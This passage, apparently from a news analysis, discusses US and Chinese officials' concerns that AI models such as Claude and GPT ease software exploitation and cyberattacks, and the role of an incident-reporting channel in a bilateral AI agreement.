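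Fear of what the models can do is a better explanation. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI made it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, ABC News reported. Bessent in turn complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Both governments could worry about this whether the gap was three months or a year, because the danger depends on how capable the models are.

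The gap does matter to the agreement's channel for reporting serious incidents, which is useful to Washington only if Chinese developers have models capable of causing them. R1 was early evidence that they soon might. Bessent still said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, because it was the best defence against the Chinese models.
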